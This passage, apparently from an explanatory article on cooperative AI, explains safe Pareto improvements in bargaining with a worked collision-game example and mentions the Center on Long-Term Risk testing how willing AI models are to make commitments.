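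If agents can't agree on what is fair, they may still be able to make disagreement less harmful. DiGiovanni recommends safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to agents' bargaining strategies that leave everyone better off whatever their original strategies were. Suppose the agents in the game at the start of this section could turn a crash into a minor collision worth 0.5 to each. If they still committed half the time, their average payoff would rise from 1.5 to 1.625. But if they adjusted to the milder collision by committing more often, they would commit two thirds of the time in the new equilibrium and average only 1.33. So the agents have to keep bargaining as though a crash were as bad as before.

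Such improvements don't require agents to share a standard of fairness or give up bargaining power, but an agent may already have made a commitment that rules them out. Agents therefore need to adopt them before making such commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports in its *Summer Update 2026* that it has begun testing how willing AI models are to make commitments.
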